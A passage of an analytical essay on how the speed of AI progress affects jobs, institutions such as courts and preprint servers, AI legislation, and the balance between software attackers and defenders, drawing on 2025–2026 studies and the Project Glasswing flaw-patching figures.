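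The time saved is also small. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026), from the same survey, estimates it at 2.2% of all work hours, or about 50 minutes in a 40-hour week when averaged over all workers. The savings grew by half a percentage point in the past year, or about a third. They would reach 10% of hours around 2040 if they kept adding half a point a year, or around 2031 if they kept growing by a third each year. Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits the slower path better, but one year of data is not enough to show which is right.

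Institutional obstacles seem to matter. Only 17% of medical secretaries use AI, although a common measure of what AI can do predicts 61%. Bick and his co-authors say the likely reason is that medical secretaries handle sensitive records. But AI use among managers rose by 22 percentage points in a year, and people who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks. Shallow use may be an early stage, especially since an office can let software do more of its work without moving to a new building.

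### Few layoffs and little hiring

Employers are not laying off an unusually large number of people. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that layoffs in September came to 1% of payrolls, and that by early November the average number of new claims for unemployment benefits was the lowest on record. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, found no clear link between AI use and employment in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

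The mix of occupations has not changed unusually fast either. A review from Brookings, a research organization in Washington, finds that it has shifted at about the same pace as in the years after 1984, when commercial computers were spreading, and after 1996, when the internet was spreading. The shift did not speed up after ChatGPT was released.

Young workers in occupations exposed to AI look worse off than the workforce as a whole. Researchers call an occupation exposed if AI could do many of its tasks or greatly speed them up. In the August 2026 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no widespread displacement in payroll records covering millions of American workers through June 2026. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young workers in less exposed occupations.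 Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. In the November 2025 version, which accounted for changes affecting each firm as a whole, the gap was 16%. Employers had adjusted mainly by employing fewer young people rather than by paying them less.

The payroll study and Yale's null result can both be right. Suppose these young workers make up 2% of the workforce. A 19% shortfall among them would lower total employment by at most about 0.4%, and many of the missing workers have probably found jobs elsewhere, which would make the drop smaller.

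*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among young workers. It rose more because unemployed people in these occupations are taking longer to find work. Kaymak found no increase in the rate at which people left jobs. Ahn and Carollo found the same pattern among workers with high exposure whose industries had also adopted AI widely. These workers still have lower unemployment than workers with low exposure and adoption, because they lose their jobs less often.

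*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a larger estimate from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and a group called RAISE US. These researchers extended the growth in white-collar jobs from 2005 to 2019 and found that the United States now has about 31.9 million, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million that trend implies. They attribute the gap to people whom employers never hired, and caution that AI may not explain all of it. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the earlier growth would have continued. White-collar employment has actually fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

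### Why hiring falls first

An employer can shrink without laying anyone off as long as it shrinks no faster than people leave. Suppose an insurer employs 1,000 claims clerks, and 150 of them retire or take other jobs each year. If AI lets the insurer manage with 50 fewer clerks next year, it hires 100 replacements instead of 150. The number of clerks falls by only 5%, but hiring falls by a third. If it needs 150 fewer, it hires nobody, and it has to lay people off only if it wants to cut more jobs than that in a year.

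The rate at which people leave their jobs is therefore roughly the limit on how fast AI can remove jobs before employers have to lay people off. It plays the same role as retirement in Autor's case for slow change, but it is higher because people also leave for other jobs. Low layoffs suggest that AI has so far been removing jobs slowly enough for employers to rely on people leaving, though some people may still be harmed.

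A pace of change that once did no harm to existing staff could start to cause layoffs without getting any faster if fewer people quit. People quit less often when other employers are not hiring, and Ahn and Carollo find that job switching has fallen most among workers with high AI exposure and adoption. If only 80 of the clerks leave each year, cutting 100 jobs in a year requires 20 layoffs.

Slow hiring also raises unemployment. If 1% of workers lose their jobs each month and 30% of unemployed people find one, unemployment settles at about 3.2%. If only 25% find one, it settles at about 3.8%, even though layoffs have not increased. Ahn and Carollo use a similar calculation to estimate that the unemployment rate the United States tends toward in normal times has risen by about 0.2 percentage points since language models arrived, though they consider the estimate quite uncertain.

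In the backlog model, a fall in the job-finding rate is a fall in the adaptation rate. It hurts everyone looking for work in the occupation, including a programmer whose employer went bankrupt for reasons unrelated to AI. But it isn't direct evidence of the crowding in Levy Yeyati's model, because people also search for longer when there are fewer vacancies, even if few others are searching.

### The layoff wave that may come later

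Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs expect the current low hiring and low firing to last about another year before AI starts to displace more people, according to Lichtenberg. One of them, Joseph Briggs, estimates that up to 9% of workers could lose their jobs during the transition. He argues that automation eliminates jobs mostly when the economy slows. Routine jobs disappeared in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not come back.

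If Briggs is right, slow adoption does not guarantee slow displacement. Firms could spend eight years learning to do without some of their staff, then lay them all off in a single recession year, when other employers are cutting jobs too. Delaying adoption would help these workers only if it also left fewer jobs to cut when the recession came. But this forecast is based on earlier machines, and weak demand may partly explain why routine jobs disappeared in past recessions.

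*Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that about 11 million American workers may need to change occupation over the next decade. The estimate ranges from 6 million to 16 million, depending partly on how fast firms adopt automation. The central figure is about 1.1 million a year, fewer than the 1.6 million people employers laid off in September 2026 alone. That comparison understates the difficulty, though, because a laid-off cook can look for another job as a cook. Ramírez and colleagues think only about one in seven of the workers changing occupation could do so with little or no retraining.

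Labor economist Guy Berger expects AI to change the job market over years and probably decades, with some individual jobs changing quickly. In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (2026), he describes "a very long sequence of irregularly staggered occasionally-rapid transitions". Telephone operators' jobs disappeared in a similar way, slowly across the country but all at once in each city. So far, even heavy use of AI has not always meant fewer jobs. Berger notes that software developers' share of American employment has risen over the past year.

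### Who bears the cost

Hiring cuts hurt people who need a job rather than those who already have one. Researchers at the Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, found that young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI fell mainly because fewer of them moved straight into a job from outside the workforce, for example from college, and only slightly because of layoffs.

Unemployed workers with long experience are also struggling to find work. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, sorted people by how steadily they had worked. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the monthly chance of finding a job fell by 13 percentage points for unemployed people who had almost always been employed, but by only 2 points for those who had moved in and out of work. In the Great Recession, it fell by 19 and 10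 points for the same two groups. The recent decline was modest among new entrants to the job market.

This and the evidence on young people can both hold, because a student who has a job waiting at graduation never counts as unemployed. If fewer students get such offers, youth employment falls, but the job-finding rate of the unemployed may hardly change.

Recent graduates have not seen unemployment jump suddenly, either. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) compared June to August 2026 with the same months of the previous four years, because unemployment among new graduates always rises in summer. They found no spike, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not searching did not change this. The national survey they used includes few recent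 graduates in any one month, so they could have missed a modest rise.

Some graduates may be taking worse jobs rather than becoming unemployed. A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), reports that among new graduates most exposed to AI, employment initially fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Much of that loss would not appear in unemployment figures. Whether it is an adjustment cost or a permanent one depends on how many of these graduates later find the work they trained for.

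### Interest rates and the hiring boom

AI spread just as several other factors were reducing the number of office jobs. Iscenko and Millet (2026) show in *Looking for the Ladder* that vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before the release of ChatGPT. The Federal Reserve had just begun raising interest rates, which makes expansion more expensive, and many technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic. Iscenko and Millet argue that employment fell later because of that hiring slowdown, as people left and firms did not replace them. Employment among 22- to 25-year-olds is especially sensitive to such a slowdown because it depends on a steady supply of new hires.

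This is a strong objection to blaming AI for the start of the decline, but it explains the 2026 gap less well. People who were 22 to 25 in June 2026 were about 18 to 21 when vacancies peaked, so most were not yet looking for graduate jobs, and a brief freeze in 2022 would hardly have affected them. Hiring must have stayed low for their age group, either because AI took over some of the work or because the effects of interest rates and overstaffing lasted for years.

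Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as early indicators rather than proof that AI caused the decline. The pattern weakens when they adjust for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and the gap is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. All4Ed (2026), an education organization, cites research by Kaymak and Alexander Cline showing that graduates' job-finding rate has been falling for decades, since long before AI arrived.

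Remote work may explain some of the rest. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that unemployment rose by one percentage point among younger workers in jobs that people can do remotely, while it fell slightly among older workers in those jobs, according to CIO Dive. Managers may not want to train beginners over video calls. AI can also help with many of these jobs, so comparing jobs by their exposure to AI could lead researchers to attribute an effect of remote work to AI.

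In *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), Borovičková and Macaluso try to measure how much of the slowdown AI could account for. Workers in less exposed occupations contributed about half of the decline in the rate at which people left unemployment between July 2023 and March 2026. Steadily employed workers in highly exposed occupations contributed at most a third. That third is an upper limit on AI's effect on this group, because high interest rates would have made some of them search longer anyway. Borovičková and Macaluso also note that a similar gap between exposed and less exposed workers opened briefly in the early 2000s, as personal computers spread, but the present gap has kept widening since 2023.

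### What would show an effect of speed

All these studies test whether AI is affecting jobs. Testing the effect of speed would require comparing groups that lose similar amounts of work over different lengths of time, and none of the studies does this.

Ahn and Carollo come closest to answering this question. They sort workers by how exposed their occupation is to AI and by how often employers in their industry ask for AI skills in job advertisements. About 24% of the labor force, including software developers and lawyers, is above average on both measures. Another 27%, including hospital nurses and construction managers, has high exposure but works in industries that have adopted less AI. Job-finding rates have fallen more in the first group than in the others.

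But software firms differ from hospitals in many ways, including how much they hired during the pandemic. The comparison also has the same problem as the China shock studies. An industry that has adopted more AI by 2026 has gone through a change that is both faster and larger so far. The effects of speed and size can be separated only if hospitals later reach software firms' level of AI use and researchers check what happened to hospital workers along the way.

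Medical secretaries might make a better test. Many of their tasks resemble those of other secretaries, and if privacy rules slow their use of AI, the slower pace has little to do with the job market. Suppose both groups eventually lose a fifth of their jobs, other secretaries over four years and medical secretaries over twelve. Researchers could compare the months of work lost per job that disappears, including months lost by young people who would have entered the occupation. If both groups lose six months per job, speed has made no difference to the average loss. Speed has probably done some of the harm if other secretaries lose nine months and medical secretaries lose six.

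Researchers could compare countries in the same way, since many of the same AI systems became available worldwide at about the same time. They would have to allow for differences in interest rates, employment law and support for people out of work. A harder problem is that workers in the slower country or occupation can watch what happens in the faster one. A medical secretary who sees other secretaries losing their jobs has years to train for something else, so she may do better because of the warning, even if the pace itself made no difference.

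## Can laws, courts and public institutions keep up?

The privacy rules that seem to slow medical secretaries' use of AI are decades older than chatbots. Old rules sometimes fit a new technology well enough. When they don't, someone has to write new ones, and people have complained for at least a century that this takes too long.

### Cultural lag, Collingridge and the pacing problem

William Ogburn, an American sociologist, argued in *Social Change* (1922) that machines usually change before laws and customs do, and that people live with a bad fit between them in the meantime. He called this delay cultural lag. One of his examples was workplace accidents. Dangerous machinery spread through American factories from about 1870, but states only began to guarantee compensation to injured workers around 1910.

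Forty years is a long lag for a technology that spread gradually. A long lag may only mean that institutions adapt very slowly, which can be true at any speed of change, so it doesn't show that technology is moving fast.

David Collingridge described a related problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. Once the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

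A faster rollout makes the dilemma worse for harms that take a fixed time to appear. Suppose a chemical makes people ill after ten years of exposure. If manufacturers take twenty years to become dependent on it, regulators have about ten years after learning of the harm before restricting the chemical becomes expensive. If manufacturers depend on it after five years, regulators learn of the harm five years after that point. But if the harm comes from a fault that shows up once in a million uses, a faster rollout reveals it sooner and after the same number of uses.

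In a 2011 book he co-edited, Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, gave two reasons why law falls behind technology, a lag known as the "pacing problem". Statutes tend to assume that technology will stay roughly as it is, and legislatures, agencies and courts have been getting slower at revising them. If he is right that these institutions are slowing, the gap would grow even if technology advanced at a constant rate.

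### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could make all of this far worse. They estimate that the research effort AI systems can supply is growing about 25-fold a year, while human research effort is growing roughly 4% a year. If AI research effort ever matches the human total and keeps growing at about that rate, they think a century of technological progress could happen in less than ten years.

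MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the hundred years after 1925 squeezed into a decade. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test a bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. If people also thought and talked ten times faster, the same events would just happen sooner. Since they can't, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining a century of normal length in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have less time to understand each development and would make more serious mistakes.

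The forecast of a compressed century is more convincing for some fields than for others. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that drug development and particle physics would speed up less than mathematics because they need slow or expensive experiments. A century of inventions also wouldn't bring a century of social change if hospitals, firms and voters adopted them at their usual pace. People's slowness, which is the danger in this argument, can therefore also delay the effects of inventions. It doesn't delay them when a few people can use an invention without waiting for anyone else, as with a new weapon, so the argument is strongest in those cases.

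Institutions can also divide up their work, which the image of people who are hardly ever awake leaves out. If new technology forces one major decision a year and each takes three years to settle, three are in progress at any time. If it forces ten a year, thirty are in progress. A government can partly cope by hiring more experts, since ten committees can study ten questions at once. But there is only one president to consult, and nobody can shorten the years it takes to try a policy and see whether it works. For decisions that depend on steps like these, I think MacAskill and Moorhouse are right.

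Their historical evidence is thin. They quote Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, who took part in the missile crisis and thought a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". That is one participant's judgment about how long leaders had for a single decision. Faster invention would bring more such decisions, but it wouldn't necessarily shorten the deadline for each.

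AI could also help people deliberate, by forecasting a policy's effects or checking the arguments for it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to help, but they describe cases where it would come too late. Someone might use AI to seize power before anyone has AI good enough to prevent it. Treaties take years to negotiate, and politicians and chief executives hold their posts for years, however good their advisers are. In 2025, civil servants in the United States and Britain who worked on sensitive matters couldn't easily use the best AI systems. Governments could change that now. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim that rapid progress would be worse overall than slow progress. They discuss slowing it down, but mostly recommend preparing early.

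### Twice as many papers

Nobody has experienced a century of change in a decade, but some institutions already receive far more work than they are used to. arXiv, a free server where scientists post papers and volunteer moderators screen them, has good records of this. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then only two years to nearly double again, to 40,363 in September 2026.

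This comparison is unusually good because the same institution, arXiv, went through two doublings in papers at different speeds. During the slow one, arXiv limited only the few people who submitted far more papers than anyone could normally write. After the fast one, it limited every submitter to two papers a month. But the second doubling also added nearly twice as many papers as the first, about 19,800 against 10,700. AI has also made papers easier to produce, so moderators may need to check each one more carefully.

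Whether speed matters here depends on whether arXiv can expand its capacity. Suppose a server's moderators can check 20,000 papers a month, and each year they can train enough new moderators to check another 5,000 a month. If submissions rise steadily from 20,000 to 40,000 a month over four years, the moderators keep up. If the same rise takes two years, the shortfall reaches 10,000 papers a month and takes another two years to close. By then about 240,000 papers have gone unchecked, a harm due entirely to speed. But if the server can't find any new moderators, it ends up 20,000 papers short every month, and slower growth only delays the problem.

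Boboris calls the cap a stopgap that gives arXiv time to improve its moderation tools and procedures. That reasoning holds only if moderation capacity can grow. So far the cap has not reduced total submissions. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of the new limit. One month is too little to judge by, but a cap on each submitter does not limit growth in the number of submitters.

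Submissions to conferences have grown even faster. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings. For 2027 it lists 1,665, although it had just limited each author to five papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* had predicted between 1,200 and 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules. It also reports that submissions rose by 50% and 66% at two similar conferences, and from 20,000 to 60,000 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

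STOC's program committee has 99 members, so the load has gone from about 8 papers per member to about 17, and higher still because several people read each paper. If submissions stopped growing, the organizers could recruit a larger committee for the following year and most of the strain would pass. Their other complaint would remain, because it doesn't depend on how fast submissions grew. AI lets people write papers on important problems without understanding them, and such authors can't answer questions about their own results. STOC now asks for a video in which an author explains the work.

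Some publishers have temporarily stopped taking submissions. SocArXiv, a server for social science papers, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. The researchers it turned away had to go elsewhere, but Cohen (2026), its director, explains that the pause relieved the moderators and gave a committee time to write a policy, which SocArXiv then published.

### Courts that can't close their doors

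Courts have to hear the cases that people bring. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that in American federal courts, the share of non-prisoner civil cases in which someone appears without a lawyer stayed near 11% for two decades, then reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. Shah and Levy also counted the motions, responses, orders and other entries in the first 180 days of these cases. By the second quarter of 2025, the volume per court was 158% above its average before modern chatbots, and the cases weren't ending any sooner.

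Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, compared court filings in the years before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Average quarterly filings rose by only 2.9%, but filings by plaintiffs without lawyers rose by 54.7%. These cases need more of a judge's attention, because judges have to read amateur filings charitably and often explain the procedure. Before the release, the share of plaintiffs without lawyers had been rising by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. Since then it has risen by about three points a year, with no clear jump at the time of the release.

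AI may not be the whole cause. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the rise began in 2021, when household debt was also climbing, and that people who can't pay their debts can't pay lawyers either. It adds that federal agencies cut back their enforcement of consumer and civil rights law in 2025, which left more people to sue for themselves. Shah and Levy acknowledge that they can't prove AI caused the rise.

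Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, tried to isolate AI's effect by comparing prisoners' petitions with other civil cases in the same 89 districts. (All three work for a company that publishes tests of legal AI.) Self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points more in the other civil cases, or 5.7 points after adjusting for the earlier trend. Since few prisoners can use a chatbot, this fits the AI explanation. But rising debt and weaker consumer protection also affect people outside prison more than people inside it, so the comparison doesn't resolve Georgetown Law's objection.

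Analysis of court complaints themselves makes a rise in AI use believable, but estimates of the exact share are shaky. Using detection software, Shah and Levy found AI-written text in 18% of a sample of complaints from early 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI in more than a third of the complaints examined in Santa Clara County, California, in 2026, up from almost none in 2022. The Stanford researchers calibrated their method with filings in which judges had caught invented citations, but they also showed that one detector could flag anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

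Even if self-representation stopped rising tomorrow, courts would still face the extra work every year. Only Congress can add federal judges, and it last passed a broad expansion in 1990. Another five or ten years would not have helped courts hire, because Congress wasn't going to give them more judges, so on this point the problem is the volume of work. Speed matters more for what courts can change themselves, such as standard forms, screening and penalties for invented citations. These take a few years to design and test, and filings have been growing fast enough to outpace them.

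Some of the extra cases come from people who have good claims and could never have afforded a lawyer, so not every extra case should count as damage. Other people gain little. Cohen-Sasson found that courts dismissed 61.1% of complaints that looked AI-written, compared with 53.6% of comparable ones that didn't. Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal warned in October 2026 that courts cannot give AI filings unlimited attention (Mach, 2026, *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings*).

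Public consultations could attract millions of fake comments even before generative AI arrived. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. One college student had submitted more than 7 million using simple software. Officials can group identical comments and read one from each group, but this gets harder when AI words every comment differently, even if the number of comments grows slowly.

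### AI laws beside AI models

The table sets the main AI laws in Europe and the United States beside models that companies released around the same time.

| Date | Law | Model |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the EU AI Act | GPT-3 (June 2020) |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force | GPT-4o (May 2024) |
| August 2025 | The Act's duties for general-purpose models begin | GPT-5 (August 2025) |
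| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the same day) |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 | Gemini 3 (the day before) |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) |
| July 2026 | Illinois's governor signs SB 315 | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) |
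| January 2027 | RAISE and SB 315 take effect | |

Legislators can act quickly. California's lawmakers passed SB 53 less than nine months after its introduction, although the governor had vetoed a more demanding bill the year before. But passing the EU's AI Act faster would not necessarily have made it better. The Commission's first draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, and legislators added them during more than two years of negotiation. If they had finished in 2022, they would probably have had to start amending the law immediately.

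AI's speed is also a poor explanation for Europe's delay. The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards companies would use to comply weren't ready. Companies that sell software for screening job applicants, for example, would rely on these standards. The committees writing them might have been just as late if AI had advanced half as fast, though the delay would have mattered less.

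The American laws avoid part of the problem by making developers disclose information. SB 53 and RAISE require the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Illinois adds yearly independent audits from 2028. A duty to report incidents doesn't go out of date when a new model appears, because it doesn't depend on lawmakers predicting what the model can do.

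Dario Amodei, who runs one of those developers, Anthropic, defends this approach but thinks it is no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, he writes that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI can go from a toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". His own company's Claude models contribute to that speed. He thinks policymakers' recent steps are at least a year behind, and he wants the government to be able to block dangerous models after independent testing, much as it can ground unsafe aircraft.

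Amodei's account of why this didn't happen earlier is close to Collingridge's. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected serious risks but couldn't say what form they would take, so a detailed law might have added paperwork and missed the real dangers. He says the company has had the same trouble with its own voluntary safety rules, where requirements that turned out to matter little could take up most of the effort. The cause there was a lack of knowledge rather than slow lawmaking, since a company can rewrite its own rules whenever it likes. Slower progress would help with that only if people could learn about the risks of future systems before those systems existed.

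Amodei has the opposite fear about medicines. A new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through testing and approval in the United States or Europe, and he expects AI to produce so many candidates that they overwhelm the system. The lag harms patients by making them wait for treatments that work. Slowing AI would shorten the queue at the regulator, but no patient would get a drug sooner. He proposes that regulators start setting standards now for when they would accept AI simulations in place of some animal tests and trials.

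### Acting within weeks

Governments can move much faster when they are frightened. On March 27, 2020, two weeks after President Trump declared the coronavirus pandemic a national emergency, Congress created the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent money to small businesses and forgave most loans if the businesses kept their staff. It opened a week later and eventually lent about $800 billion. This is the strongest reply to the claim that institutions can't keep up, because Congress adapted much faster than it usually does.

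Haste made the US Paycheck Protection Program expensive. In *The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program* (2022), David Autor and other economists estimated that 94% of small businesses received a loan, but only 23% to 34% of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. Most of the rest went to business owners and shareholders. Each job saved for a year cost between $169,000 and $258,000. The economists concluded that the United States could act fast only by giving money to almost everyone, because it had no administrative system for identifying the firms in trouble. Other rich countries had such systems and targeted their aid better.

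A crisis response also requires an obvious crisis. Legislators knew within days that restaurants had closed. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that AI might advance in steps too small to cause alarm individually, and they suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger, such as the point at which AI does half the work of machine learning researchers. Governments would then know when to act quickly, but they would still need to have decided beforehand what to do.

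## Does rapid progress favor attackers over defenders?

Attackers and defenders both search software for security flaws, and AI is making both faster. A common view is that AI will help defenders more in the long run but could help attackers more during the transition. Anthropic, for example, expects developers to eventually fix flaws before they ship code, but thinks attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies are careless about releasing models that can find those flaws. If this view is right, it may matter how quickly the transition happens and who gets the tools first.

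### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

Suppose people find 10 flaws a week in a program and each takes four weeks to repair. About 40 flaws are then open at any time (10 a week times four weeks). If AI raises discovery to 30 a week and repairs still take four weeks, about 120 are open. Both totals are the ceiling r/k from the backlog model, with people clearing about a quarter of the backlog each week.

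That calculation assumes that the programmers who maintain the software can repair three times as many flaws when reports triple. If they can repair only 12 a week, the backlog grows by 18 a week, passes 900 within a year, and keeps growing until discovery slows to 12 a week.

Discovery eventually slows because a program has a limited number of flaws. If it has 1,000 and AI finds 30 a week, AI will have found them all in about 33 weeks. Maintainers who repair 12 a week will still have 600 left, which will take them another 50 weeks. They would finish on the same date if AI found only 12 a week. The program would still have 600 unrepaired flaws after 33 weeks, but nobody would have found them yet.

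A long repair list does no harm by itself, and it lets maintainers fix the worst flaws first. It becomes dangerous when attackers have equally good tools and can find the same 600 flaws. Faster discovery favors attackers when both sides can search faster but repair stays slow.

### How long each side takes

Organizations are slow to repair security flaws. Moody's, the credit rating company, found that they take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit (reported in Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). The security company Detectify looked at 1,293 firms and found that between 86% and 97% of their open serious flaws had been open for more than 90 days (reported in Zorz, 2026, *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*). Detectify's figures make repair look slower than it usually is, because a flaw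 fixed within a day rarely shows up in a count of open ones.

Attackers are sometimes much quicker than defenders. The security company VulnCheck keeps a list of flaws that attackers have exploited. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 2026* reports that 29% of the flaws added in 2025 were exploited on or before the day they were published, up from 23.6% in 2024. The share fell to 23.4% in the first half of 2026, according to ThreatCluster's *Hackers Exploit Vulnerabilities Before CVE Publication in 2026*. Faster patching after publication cannot prevent the first attacks on these flaws.

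Many other flaws stay useful to attackers for a long time. In *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, Heaton (2026) analyzed 1,656 flaws that the US government lists as exploited. The median gap between publication and confirmed exploitation was 272 days, and for 47% of the flaws it was more than a year. The government's list began in 2021 and includes many older flaws, so the true gaps are probably shorter.

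In Heaton's data, officials had confirmed attacks on 23% of the flaws within a week of publication and on 30% within 30 days. A firm that cut its patching time from 87 days to seven would still be too late for about 23% of these flaws, down from at least 30%.

Whether AI has helped attackers so far is less clear. Rapid7, another security company, counted 146 serious new flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before. But researchers are also publishing far more flaws, and VulnCheck reports that the share known to have been exploited fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. The number of exploited flaws still rose 10% over the previous six months, but the number published rose faster.

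### When more capability helps the defender

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that more investment by both sides can help attackers at first and defenders later. The paper compares this to building a wall along a border. Half a wall is nearly useless because an invader can go around it, so a country that doubles its spending and finishes the wall becomes much more than twice as safe.

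Their model of software works in a similar way. A program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A at random and the defenders find D at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defenders missed, which on average number

A × (N − D)/N

If the program has ten flaws and each side finds two, the attacker has 1.6 usable flaws on average. If each side finds five, the attacker has 2.5. If each finds all ten, the attacker has none. The level of capability therefore matters as well as how fast it grows, because the same improvement in tools makes software less safe when both sides find few flaws and safer when they find most of them.

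But in the model, a flaw becomes useless to attackers as soon as defenders find it. The table shows what happens if defenders repair only some of the flaws they find.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 10 | Attacker's usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | If they repair half | If they repair a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 7.4 |
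| 10 | 0 | 5.0 | 9.0 |

If defenders repair half the flaws or fewer, they never gain the advantage, however good the tools become. Long-run optimism about AI therefore depends as much on repairing flaws as on finding them.

In the model, faster progress can also raise the peak number of usable flaws while lowering the total. Suppose ten new flaws appear each year, both sides gradually improve from finding none to finding all ten, and defenders get each improvement a year after attackers do. If attackers take ten years to go from none to all ten, they peak at about 3.0 usable flaws a year and have about 22 in total. If they take five years, they peak at about 3.6 but have only about 14 in total, because the dangerous middle period ends sooner. Faster progress is worse in this case only if harm rises very steeply with the number of usable flaws, or if there is a breaking point between the two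 peaks. This result depends on defenders repairing what they find. If they can repair only a tenth of it, no safe period follows, and faster progress brings on the worst level sooner.

Garfinkel and Dafoe think the short-run effect of automated flaw discovery is ambiguous, partly because people using similar tools may find the same flaws. If defenders find and repair exactly the same five flaws as the attacker, the attacker has none left instead of 2.5. Nobody knows how much the flaws found by today's AI systems overlap.

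### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start. It had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not release the model to the public, but offered access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). Staged release can also help find faults in an AI system, but the main purpose here was to let defenders repair their own software before similar models became widely available.

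According to Anthropic, it and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws by May 22. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. The table compares the May counts from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* with those Anthropic (2026) published on its dashboard in November. The counts include flaws found by other Claude models.

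| Open-source software | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed by human reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to deal with the remaining 4,458, even if no more reports arrived. This is close to the case of fixed repair capacity. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to write patches.

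The real backlog could be smaller. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, and many are probably not worth acting on. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analyzed, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor. Maintainers also fix some flaws without announcing it, so the count of patches may be too low.

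It could also be larger, since a published patch protects only people who install it. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review, found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, about a third of the number on its dashboard. Both sources report that flaws are being found faster than they are fixed.

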